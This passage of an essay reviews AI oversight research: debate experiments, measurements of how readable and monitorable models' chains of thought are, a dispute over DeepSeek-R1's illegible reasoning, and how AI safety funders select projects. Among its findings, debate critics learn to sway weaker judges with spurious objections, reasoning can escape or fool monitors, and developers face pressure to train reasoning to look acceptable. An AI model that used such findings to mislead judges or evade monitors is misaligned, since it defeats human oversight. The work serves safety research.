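Greater skill raises both ratings, and the judge becomes more accurate only if C rises by more than W. By this formula, 76% accuracy means that arguing for the truth gives a debater an advantage of about 200 rating points, and 88% means about 350. The advantage grew with skill, probably because a better debater can find the quotation that exposes a false account, and the opponent has no equally good quotation to answer it with. A single adviser has no opponent to expose a false account. In the study, selecting advisers for persuasiveness helped them most when they were wrong.

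This also explains why approval could match the truth here but not in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Their reward models judged an argument that nobody had challenged, with no text to check it against. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge couldn't tell. They also tested models that already tended to be honest, and the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read the text. A debater that also reasoned much better than its judge might mislead it with arguments that the judge can't follow.

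Other experiments have had mixed results. Earlier, short debates between people on the same data set did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared how reliably a weaker judge scored a stronger model's answers with a debate, with a single adviser, and with the answer alone, and found that debate helped. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best, although all four worked less well as the supervised model grew stronger.

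Khan and colleagues chose among arguments but did not train the debaters, and training applies more pressure. In a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, models trained through debate became more accurate at mathematics, but the critic also learned to sway a weaker AI judge with spurious objections. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge scores unchallenged answers. With debate, however, the judge remained reliable throughout, and the trained model's accuracy peaked higher and did not decline afterwards. Debate training therefore risks teaching models to raise spurious objections, but it does not always do so.

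The type of judge may also matter, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports. This difference is awkward for developers because training requires far more verdicts than people can supply, and AI judges are the usual substitute. The paper tests whether panels of judges make a debate harder to win dishonestly, since different judges may not share the same weaknesses.

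In alignment research, the harder problem is finding evidence for debaters to cite. Models debating a story or a program can quote the text or run the code. But if they are debating whether a proposed experiment would reveal deception in a future AI system, much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, so the judge would again have to decide which side sounded more convincing.

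## Measurements of how readable models' reasoning is

The models in the training experiments wrote answers and arguments for a judge, but a chain of thought helps a monitor only if the model did not write it to please the monitor. It therefore matters why the reasoning is readable as well as how readable it is.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains how a model's reasoning differs from its answers. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, without scoring the reasoning itself. Training can penalise a plan to cheat that appears in the answer, but does not penalise one that appears only in the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore still contain things that training has removed from the answers.

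On hard tasks, a model has to write down some of its reasoning. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, processes each token through a fixed number of layers. It can carry a result from its later layers back to its earlier ones only by writing text, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. People may not be able to understand that text. On easier tasks, models don't need to write out their reasoning but tend to do so anyway, and further training could change that tendency.

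Judges can still influence the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to write pleasing answers may also change how it reasons. If judges can see the reasoning, they may prefer answers whose reasoning they like.

### Legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues score both legibility and coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. Both scores run from 0 to 4. A trace (one written-out chain of thought) gets a 4 for coverage if the person who asked the question could follow it to the model's answer without having to work out any substantial step themselves.

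The AI grader's instructions give the example of finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A full derivation in German, in reply to an English question, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A trace in which the model writes only that it must compute the square root of 25 gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage.

The researchers scored only hard tasks, because on easy ones the written reasoning may not contribute to the answer. To test the grader, they deliberately damaged good reasoning traces. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut legibility scores to half the maximum or less, while deleting steps lowered coverage scores and often left legibility unchanged. They then graded five models from 2025.

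| Model | Legibility | Coverage | Legibility with a second AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% | 93.6% |

Quite different problems could produce these averages. Qwen3's 95.3% for coverage could mean that about one trace in five lost a single point, or that one in twenty lost all four. A monitor could cope with the first case much more easily. The grader reported some serious gaps, such as Qwen3 traces that guessed at a crucial step and R1 traces that left out most of the calculations.

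The grader is also a strong model. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that its ability determines which steps it requires a trace to spell out, so a weaker reader might be unable to follow a trace that received full marks.

### Whether a weaker model can use the reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues used much weaker readers, two small models with about 1 and 4 billion parameters. The 84,396 traces came from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The researchers compared how much the traces helped only on problems that all 12 models had solved.

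Models' accuracy was weakly negatively correlated (−0.39) with how much their traces helped the small models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for helpfulness. OpenReasoning-32B ranked second for helpfulness, though it was right only 58% of the time. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were exceptions, tying for third in accuracy and ranking first and third for helpfulness.

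The published ranks of the 12 models have a correlation of only about −0.17, which becomes −0.56 without Kimi-K2 and R1. Roytburg and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.42 to −0.36 for their estimate of −0.39, but if each model counts as one observation, the interval is about −0.8 to 0.2. The study shows that an accurate model can write reasoning that a weaker one can't use, but it is poor evidence that accuracy and helpfulness generally conflict.

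Longer traces helped more, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and helpfulness. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per trace and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716. Developers who shorten reasoning to save money may therefore remove steps that a weak reader needs. Length doesn't explain the negative correlation between helpfulness and accuracy, which was still −0.37 after the researchers controlled for length. The models ranked in much the same order when the researchers ignored everything from the answer's first appearance onwards, so helpfulness didn't come only from revealing the answer early.

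They also asked small models to act as monitors and judge whether a trace had reached the right answer. In mathematics, a larger share of the monitor's alarms were justified when a model's traces were more helpful, with a correlation of 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for the models' own errors. In logic puzzles with planted errors, more helpful traces came with fewer false alarms, but the monitor caught no more of the errors. In science, helpfulness made no difference once the researchers controlled for length. The small models may have been able to follow the science traces without being able to check them, since a small model can redo a line of arithmetic but can't verify a chemistry fact it never learned.

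Planted errors can make monitoring look easier than it is. The monitor's score combines false alarms and missed errors, with 1 being perfect. It was 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics traces with planted errors and 0.47 on those with natural ones. The natural errors came from problems that most of the models had failed, so harder problems may explain some of the drop. For R1, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.85.

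On problems that all 12 models had solved, three reward models, including one built to grade reasoning step by step, gave individual traces scores that were almost uncorrelated with the traces' helpfulness (correlations between −0.09 and 0.02). Training a model to raise these scores would therefore do little to keep its reasoning useful to a weaker reader.

The two measures also rank some models differently. The strong grader used by Emmons and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B nearly full marks and scored it slightly above R1 for legibility, yet R1's traces helped small models far more. A strong reader can probably fill in steps that GPT-OSS-120B skips.

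### Whether readable reasoning is valid or useful

Human readers were less impressed by R1's reasoning. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. The training data paired correct answers with one of four kinds of reasoning: R1's own traces, an AI model's summaries of those traces, its explanations of them, or short correct derivations written by a program. Training on R1's own traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the program's derivations did worse than the summaries and explanations.

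The researchers then showed 100 people five examples each, with 25 people seeing each kind of reasoning. When asked whether they could follow every step without confusion, people gave R1's traces 3.46 out of 5, the summaries 4.54 and the program's derivations 4.84. They also found R1's traces by far the most mentally demanding.

So the reasoning that was best for training models was the hardest for people to read. Length could explain both results, because longer traces give a model more to learn from and a person more to read, and the study did not compare traces of equal length. The ratings also show that reasoning can get a nearly perfect score from an AI grader and still tire a human reader, because the rubric of Emmons and colleagues doesn't penalise repetition or wrong turns.

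A trace can also be easy to follow but invalid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained a very small model on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On problems with 23 operations, the model answered 58% correctly, and 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems had invalid traces.

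More than half of those invalid traces had correct arithmetic and the correct form but used the wrong quantity in a step, so a monitor who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error. For example, one added the number of manatees where the problem required the number of salivary glands, when both were 21.

Some of these answers were correct by luck, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22 and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. But assuming nearly all the valid traces led to correct answers, about 30% of the invalid traces did too, twice the rate for always answering 0.

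Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. A model trained on lightly shuffled text solved 60% of the 23-operation problems, about the same as the model trained on clean text, although none of its traces passed the program's check. The check is strict, and a person might still understand a sentence with a few words out of order. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems of familiar length, mainly the shorter ones. These models were tiny and learned by imitation, so the percentages may not apply to large reasoning models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that writing out reasoning improves the large models' answers, but the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them.

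### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1's near-perfect legibility score conflicts with the results of *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a paper Jose presented at NeurIPS in 2025. Jose gave R1 100 graduate-level science questions, three times each, and had GPT-4o score the reasoning for illegibility. The paper reported an average score of 4.3, with 29.4% of the traces scoring 7 or more, which meant they were largely gibberish. One trace included the words "different fates takeoffwhetherdenumg products".

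The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and rarely seen anything like this. Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies hosting open models. In nostalgebraist's experience, badly configured hosts made R1 produce "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words, in its final answers as well as its reasoning. Jose replied that, as he remembered, the hosts with legible reasoning were the ones running a compressed version of the model.

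*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes how nostalgebraist then reran Jose's code on the host Novita. Jose's requests had all gone to another host, Targon. Both hosts appeared to use the same kind of compression, so compression could not explain the difference.

| | Jose's data (Targon) | Rerun (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
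| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The 20.3% is nostalgebraist's own count from Jose's data, and nostalgebraist could not work out why the paper's figure was higher.

The accuracy figures suggest that Targon was the host at fault. If Novita had been running a damaged copy of R1, its answers should have been worse than Targon's, but they were better. On the questions where Targon's traces were most illegible, Targon got 78% wrong and Novita got 48% wrong. Choosing the questions by Targon's worst output exaggerates this gap, but Novita also did better across all the questions. Nobody could compare either host with DeepSeek's own service, which no longer offered R1.

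Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have tested how well R1 performed on different hosts and aimed higher than "defensible to reviewers". It was his first time writing up results as a paper, and he had felt the claims should be substantial and clean. In hindsight, he thought a blog post about some of the results would have been better.

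This is an unusually frank account of how the prospect of peer review can shape research. A reviewer could easily understand a chart of illegibility scores, but to check the scores, they would have had to find out how a hosting company had set up its servers.

Jose still thought the paper had evidence that models make some use of illegible text, and that its results for Qwen, another family of models, probably depended less on the host. He also argued that it is worrying if a model can use text that people can't monitor, even if it would reason better in plain English. The rerun did not test whether R1 had made any use of the gibberish, but 42 of the 60 worst traces in Jose's data ended in wrong answers.

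Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers, which would have left out most of those traces, so their 99.2% supports the rerun less than it seems to. AI graders are also a source of doubt. Jose had heard that his grader gave high illegibility scores to some traces that were merely hard to follow. The post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes the limits of such graders and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

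### Whether training by outcome makes reasoning drift

The rerun did not settle whether reasoning becomes less readable when developers reward only the answer. Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) argues that it can, citing Jose's finding without mentioning the rerun. The paper measures drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human language and the model's output, including both reasoning and answer. It proves that rewarding only the answer allows unlimited drift, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Supervised training, in which a model imitates fixed examples, keeps drift below some limit.

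The paper also proves that loosening any limit on drift would allow a higher reward. It concludes from this that developers may be unable to make frontier models' reasoning easier to monitor without making the models less capable.

The proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because drift in this sense can grow while the reasoning stays the same. Suppose people reach the right answer to a question 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time. If a model writes exactly the reasoning people would write but gives the right answer with probability p, its drift is

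0.9·ln(0.9/p) + 0.1·ln(0.1/(1 − p))

This is 0.14 when the model is right 99% of the time and 0.60 when it is right 99.99% of the time, and it has no upper limit as p approaches 1, even though the model has only become more reliable than people. Sullivan and Koller recognise that the drift can lie entirely in the answers. They reply that if a model wrote typical human reasoning on problems people usually get wrong and then gave the right answer, it would have to mean something different by the words. But the model could instead write a clear, correct argument that few people would have thought of, which would also count as drift even though a monitor could still read it.

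Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, either by outcome or by supervised training on worked solutions, and had other small models guess each answer from part of the reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder for the other models to use after training by outcome than after supervised training. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so it had less new behaviour to discover, but three models are too few to establish that explanation. The experiment also compares two kinds of training, so it can't show whether training by outcome made the reasoning less readable than it was at the start.

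DeepSeek's experience is better evidence of drift. Sullivan and Koller report that R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained only on outcomes, was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly less effective. R1's readable traces in the rerun are therefore partly the result of deliberate training, and don't show what training on outcomes alone does. Mixing languages is a mild form of drift, though, since bilingual people do it too and a bilingual monitor could follow it.

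There are also reasons to expect reasoning to stay readable without such a reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that models first learn from large amounts of human text, which gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. Sullivan and Koller cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. If so, a model that starts with readable reasoning is likely to keep it unless another way of writing earns more reward.

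People who expect drift can answer that companies rarely disclose how they trained their models' reasoning. A commercial model might reason in fluent English because it was trained on tidy examples, in which case its fluency would not be evidence about the effects of training by outcome. The objection is reasonable, but if any readable reasoning can be attributed to undisclosed training, no observation of a commercial model could count against the theory. Only experiments with a fully public training process can show whether reasoning stays readable because of tidy examples or because training by outcome doesn't cause drift.

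Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ran experiments of this kind, mainly on a small Qwen model. They measured how much the model relied on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at many points and recording how much the probability of its final answer changed. They tested whether the reasoning was complete by removing the answer from it and checking whether another model would reach the same conclusion with and without seeing the question.

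After training by outcome on 40 tasks, the model relied less on its reasoning in 19 of them, and the reasoning was less complete in 17. In the examples given, the reasoning shrank to vague plans that restated the task, rather than turning into a strange language. One plan listed operations to perform on a grid of numbers but included none of the intermediate grids. On tasks where both reliance and completeness ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. The model could evidently do those tasks without writing anything useful, which supports Emmons and colleagues' decision to score only hard tasks.

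Yu and colleagues largely reversed this. On eight of the worst tasks, they trained the model on 64 worked examples from a stronger model before training it by outcome. Completeness then reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without the examples, and accuracy was higher too. Adding a direct reward for either measure also improved the reasoning and left accuracy about the same. Keeping reasoning readable therefore doesn't always reduce performance, as it did for DeepSeek.

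*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a training method in which a weaker model continues a stronger model's partial reasoning and the reward depends on the final answer. The weaker model therefore has to reach the correct answer, whereas in prover-verifier games a strong model can learn to convince the weaker one of a wrong answer. Of the tokens whose frequency had changed most under ordinary training, 91% moved back towards the weaker model's usage under tandem training. However, similar vocabulary is only a rough sign of legibility, and a person may need different things from the text than a small model does.

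### Advice not to make reasoning "look nice"

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), which recommends norms for the AI industry, advises developers not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal. Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable can hide problems instead of removing them. The Forum also does not recommend that companies publish their models' reasoning, because customers and critics might then press them to make it look acceptable. Korbak and colleagues take no position on publication, because users who can see the reasoning could also report problems in it.

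The Forum allows for exceptions, because rewarding good individual steps might improve a model's safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability. Emmons and colleagues are stricter about their own scores, advising against using them as a training target because of Goodhart's law.

The direct rewards that Yu and colleagues tested fall between these positions. They reward reasoning for containing usable steps rather than for looking harmless, but a model could still learn to raise the score in some unintended way. The researchers worried that it would repeat the question in its reasoning, so they also used a stricter measure that removed such repetition, and still found an improvement. This check rules out repetition but not other shortcuts. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the rewarded reasoning made misbehaviour easier or harder to detect.

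Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding which models to train and release. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who sees a decline during training could go back to an earlier version of the model. The developer would still be acting as an evaluator selecting a model, but choosing among a few saved versions puts much less pressure on the reasoning than rewarding it at every step of training, so the scores should remain informative for longer.

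## Arguments and case reports from AI safety funding and research

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, a problem the company understood well enough to measure. This case does not fit the assumption, made in a widely discussed argument about legibility, that leaders usually hold a system back for problems they understand. That argument and the published accounts of how AI safety funders choose projects are testimony from people in the field and do not rest on systematic data.

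### Wei Dai's argument

In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, sorts safety problems by whether company leaders and policymakers understand them. His argument has five steps:

1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while a safety problem they understand appears unsolved.
2. They may well release it while a problem they don't understand remains unsolved.
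3. Solving an understood problem therefore removes a reason to wait, which brings the release forward and leaves less time for the obscure problems.
4. So work on well-understood problems does little to prevent a catastrophe and may make one more likely, while work on obscure problems doesn't have this cost.
5. Making an obscure problem understandable is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

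Dai would rather explain obscure problems than try to solve them directly, because a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem its leaders don't recognise. He also expects researchers and funders to neglect many of the same problems, because they too find them hard to understand.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the first step. Let h be the chance that leaders wait until an understood problem is solved, and L the risk of catastrophe if they release the system without a solution. Let D be the extra risk from having less time for the obscure problems. If leaders wait, someone will solve the problem eventually, so an extra researcher only brings the release forward, at a cost of D. If they don't wait, her work removes the risk L from a system that they would have released anyway. The expected benefit of her work is

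(1 − h)·L − h·D

This is positive when h is below L/(L + D). If the unsolved problem would add 10 percentage points of risk and the lost time would add 2, her work is harmful only if leaders are more than 83% likely to wait. If both would add the same risk, the threshold is 50%. These numbers are invented, but Dai's conclusion holds only if leaders are fairly patient or the obscure problems are very dangerous.

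### Whether leaders would wait

Many replies to Dai dispute the first step, which one commenter calls "the halt assumption". This commenter points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expects competition to push companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third compares AI companies to other online software firms, which release products early because they can fix them later.

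These examples show that leaders tolerate some failures they understand, but they are weaker evidence about whether leaders would tolerate failures they believe could kill many people. As another commenter says, the systems released so far haven't been that dangerous, so releasing them was much less risky.

Dai replies that companies do hold systems back because of some problems. His examples are left-wing political bias at xAI and, at most companies, models that say they want to exterminate humanity or that help terrorists on request. If other understood problems don't delay a release, he would apply the argument only to problems that do delay one. This makes the first step true by definition, but the argument then covers much less safety research.

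Dai wrote the post after feeling uneasy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter replied that Anthropic would be extremely unlikely to slow down because of a mediocre specification of how its models should behave, so if Carlsmith improved that specification, the models would be safer and would arrive no sooner.

The objection from competition also weakens Dai's remedy. If leaders wait only one time in five, explaining an obscure problem to them will delay a release only that often. The explanation might still attract researchers who solve the problem, but it would no longer be almost as good as a solution.

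The second step has better support. OpenAI's decision to launch the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' vague unease is a small example.

The third step assumes that research on an understood problem makes the problem look closer to being solved. One commenter notes that it can do the opposite. Researchers who study defences against jailbreaks often find that the defences fail, which gives a cautious company or government more reason to wait. Two other replies argue that a sufficiently capable system could cause a disaster during training or testing, which delaying its release would not prevent.

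### Whether the obscure problems matter

Several readers asked Dai for examples. He had left them out because most people would not understand a truly obscure problem or would dismiss it, and the argument would then be about the example. He later published a list of problems he has tried to explain over the years.

One useful case from the replies is a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it. Even if it worked perfectly, someone would have to decide who may correct it, and the public might demand that it replace right answers to moral questions with wrong ones. Another is gradual disempowerment, in which most people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more work and decisions, even though the systems do what their owners want. One commenter observes that some readers find this danger obvious, while others think it disappears once alignment is solved.

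The commenter who questioned the halt assumption also suggests that legibility may be a fairly good guide to importance. If so, r in the worked model would be positive for research problems as well as for proposals, and Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to fruitless ones. Dai cites a philosopher who considers some of the neglected problems important but has found little interest in them among AI researchers. We would expect this lack of interest if the researchers don't understand the problems, but also if they understand them and think they can wait.

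Past cases could help settle this. Dai believes some of his problems have become more legible over time, but a problem can become widely understood without turning out to be important. A better test would be to count how many of the problems that most researchers once dismissed as obscure later caused real trouble and how many never did, but nobody in the discussion offers such a count.

Legible problems may also be easier to solve. Dai's comparison assumes that legible and illegible problems are equally tractable, but a commenter replies that legibility and tractability go together, because researchers can experiment on a problem once they can demonstrate it in a model. On this view, work on a danger is most valuable shortly before the danger becomes real, when it is also easiest to see.

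Dai partly anticipates this objection and attributes another form of it to Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. The argument is that aligning today's models may teach researchers what they need to know to align much stronger ones. Dai answers that still more obscure problems may be a better target. Another commenter has a more basic worry about RLHF, that progress on the obvious problems often makes the obscure ones worse. The training experiments give this worry some support, but they don't show how often ordinary RLHF has that effect.

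### Explaining problems as a remedy

Dai concludes from his remedy that once researchers have made a problem legible, further work on solving it may become harmful if other problems remain obscure, so they should move on to those. A commenter objects that people come to understand a problem gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem is a good way to explain it. The objection seems right for problems that researchers can demonstrate, because an executive who has watched a model deceive its testers probably needs less persuading than one who has read an essay about deception.

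In a later exchange, Dai agrees that the top priority may be to convince leaders not to base their decisions only on the problems they understand. Researchers would then not have to explain every problem separately. But leaders would still need some way to decide when it was safe to proceed. A warning about problems nobody can explain applies equally to every system, and people with no real problem in mind could give the same warning.

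Some of the disagreement is about which problems count as obscure. One commenter suggests that many researchers who work on current models already believe they are solving problems that executives don't yet understand. They also expect the remaining dangers to become obvious as AI improves, as some did after the release of ChatGPT. These researchers could accept every step of Dai's argument without changing their work. Dai, however, expects important philosophical problems to remain obscure until it is too late.

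### How two safety funders choose

Dai's suspicion about funders has some direct support. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). It acknowledged that the list is "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and isn't meant to rank areas by importance. It especially wanted to fund eight of the areas, such as tests of whether an AI system could sabotage its developers without getting caught. It set a high bar for funding three: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.

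Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) gives two reasons for its high bar for moonshots and basic research on the nature of agency. The staff think such work has a poor record of progress, and they add that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". As in the worked model, it is sensible for them to be cautious about proposals they can't judge well. But they also encouraged applicants with several ideas to choose a different area, so some of the obscure ideas will never have reached them.

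Mathematics alone was not a disadvantage. One of the starred areas, estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour, was a favourite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. The staff preferred test cases there in which researchers could also find the true probability by brute force. They seem to have welcomed difficult theory when someone could check the answer, so the high bar may have more to do with how easily work can be checked than with how easily it can be understood.

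In a funding round for the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cut more than 800 applications to 101 and then to 60. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the procedure, which the table compares with Open Philanthropy's.

| Stage | Open Philanthropy | AISI | How legibility could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Marks favoured and disfavoured areas | Publishes research priorities and five criteria | Researchers may drop ideas that the funder would struggle to judge |
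| First text | 300 words | Up to 1,200 words on the problem, deliverables and budget | Applicants have little room to explain an unfamiliar method |
| Follow-up | More details and a short video call, with longer discussions for large grants | Four weeks of work with a "research sponsor" | Applicants can clear up confusion, but only if they get this far |
| Decision | Staff, within about two months | A panel that is independent of the sponsors | Evaluators may share a taste for familiar plans |
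| Payment | After legal checks | Usually monthly, after reports on milestones | Work with predictable steps is easier to report on |

AISI did most of its selection using the short first text. If the scores at each stage followed a bell curve, the shortlisted applications averaged 1.64 standard deviations above the mean of all applications, while the funded ones averaged only 0.65 above the mean of the shortlist. Help from a research sponsor probably made the shortlisted proposals easier to judge, but it came after the first stage, when a hard-to-understand proposal was most likely to be rejected.

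AISI planned to announce the shortlist one week after the deadline. At 250 words a minute, reading 800 applications of 1,200 words once would take 64 hours, which is manageable for a small team but leaves little time to look up unfamiliar mathematics. The first stage may have taken longer than planned. Final decisions were due in November 2025 under the guidance, and the government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

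Several of AISI's criteria reward clear plans. A feasible proposal should have "clearly defined objectives, methodology, and expected outcomes", and an actionable one should lead to "clear, tangible outputs". A researcher who wants to find out whether a new branch of mathematics applies to AI may have neither. The innovation criterion, however, favours work that goes beyond small improvements.

Highly theoretical work did win funding. The UK AI Security Institute describes one project by economists at Yale and MIT on designing rules and incentives for AI systems, and another by Stanford researchers on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The institute picked these examples to show the range of its portfolio, and it hasn't described the applications it rejected. Well-known professors also lead both teams, so reviewers who couldn't follow every detail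 could rely on the professors' records. A less established researcher with an equally difficult proposal might have done worse.

### Pressure to tell a grand story

Applicants describe pressure to be persuasive as well as clear. In *Grant applications and grand narratives*, Elizabeth (2023) discusses three funders that ask applicants how their project will affect the world or humanity's long-term prospects. She usually wanted money for something narrow, such as testing vegans in the effective altruism community for nutritional deficiencies. The question made her projects seem "small and sad", and she felt an urge to claim more impact than she believed in, and with more certainty. Jose felt a similar pull towards clean, substantial claims when writing up his results on illegible reasoning.

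Elizabeth resisted the urge, but she thinks the question favours people who don't. It also discourages modest people from applying. While drafting an application to review the research on stimulants, she found herself adding a protocol for people to test their own medication. She had no wish to develop it and removed it before applying. She later won a grant with a very brief explanation of its benefits, helped by knowing the judges well enough to guess what they would accept. An equally good applicant from outside might not have been able to do that.

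The nutrition project also shows how hard it is to give an honest answer in advance. Its main benefit came after she wrote about iron deficiency and prominent people in the community got tested on their own. She hadn't expected iron to be the main problem, and would have felt uncomfortable promising to influence people by writing. An accurate plan would have looked weak, and making it more impressive would probably have made it wrong.

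A commenter on *Grant applications and grand narratives* defends the funders, arguing that they want as much impact as possible for their money, so applicants will exaggerate whatever the form asks about, and experienced evaluators learn to notice. The commenter also argues that an applicant who can tell a convincing story about large effects is more likely to have a project that could produce them. Elizabeth replies that a good understanding of the problem matters more than a grand vision, and that rewarding the vision attracts people who understand the problem poorly. Neither offers data, but her view implies that r is low for this kind of persuasiveness, while the commenter's implies that it is fairly high.

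The same commenter had used ChatGPT to describe a finished project in the kind of prose institutions like. Elizabeth feared that this would become the usual solution, because such tools can also make a project seem well thought out when it isn't. She would rather have funders ask for a range of outcomes, from disappointing to extremely good, so that applicants could describe their hopes without presenting them as forecasts. She also suggested letting applicants compare their project with one the funder had already supported, which she found much easier than estimating an effect on human survival.

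Political advocates complain that safety grantmakers who used to be researchers prefer to fund research because they can judge a study more easily than a lobbying campaign. This explanation is plausible and fits Open Philanthropy's remark about familiarity. But advocates compete with researchers for the same money, and grantmakers may have other reasons to prefer research. Some of these advocates want funders to score every application against published criteria, so that rejected applicants can see why they were turned down.

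Such a list would give applicants a clearer target and make it harder for grantmakers to favour their friends or their own subject without noticing. But a formal procedure can reward clear plans at least as strongly as an informal one. AISI's published criteria include "tangible outputs", which are much easier to score than a promising idea.

### The funders' side

Funders who can't investigate everything need some way to choose. In *Some ways I think about evaluating grant applications*, an evaluator for two grant programmes gives credit for "concrete, legible accomplishments". A link to finished work lets a reader check what an applicant can do, so this preference favours work that can be checked as well as work that is easy to understand. It can also help outsiders, because unknown applicants can point to their results instead of relying on a famous university or a mutual friend.

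The same evaluator likes coworking spaces, events and public information resources partly because they are hard to fake. Theoretical research lacks this advantage because a reader can't verify it with a visit. But the evaluator has also come to value some work with indirect benefits. They once saw training programmes for researchers as an unnecessary layer of management, but changed their mind after graduates of one programme, MATS, produced good alignment research. That evidence became available only after other funders had taken the risk.

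Low-effort applications are a growing problem for open calls. This evaluator runs applications through an AI-text detector, rejects incomplete ones and checks that the applicants are real people with suitable backgrounds. For research grants, that usually means a doctorate and a research job, or current study towards them. These rules leave more time for serious proposals, but they will occasionally exclude an unusual researcher whose work is hard to judge in any other way.

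One alternative is to trust people instead of plans. The evaluator gives extra credit to applicants she or he already knows and respects, reasoning that years of acquaintance reveal more than a form. This lets a trusted researcher pursue an idea that the funder doesn't understand, but not a stranger with the same idea. It therefore reduces the pressure to be legible but increases the advantage of insiders, and the evaluator accepts that funders must guard against cliques. Public funders such as AISI also have to account for their spending, which is difficult if the only reason for a grant is that a staff member admires the applicant.

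An adviser to donors argues in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) that funders lose a lot of value by being too cautious. Finding a $1 million project that produces ten times the funder's minimum value per dollar creates a surplus of $9 million, while finding one that produces 1.5 times the minimum creates only $500,000. By the same arithmetic, an obscure $1 million proposal is worth funding if it has more than a one in ten chance of producing ten times the minimum, even if it would otherwise produce nothing.

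A funder who can't follow a proposal will struggle to tell whether its chance of success is one in ten or one in a thousand. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* recommends asking any funders who have already turned the proposal down, since they may have known something discouraging. It also warns that a funder with a reputation for backing impressive plans it can't assess will receive more of them. Many of these points, it says, come from reasoning and not from experience.

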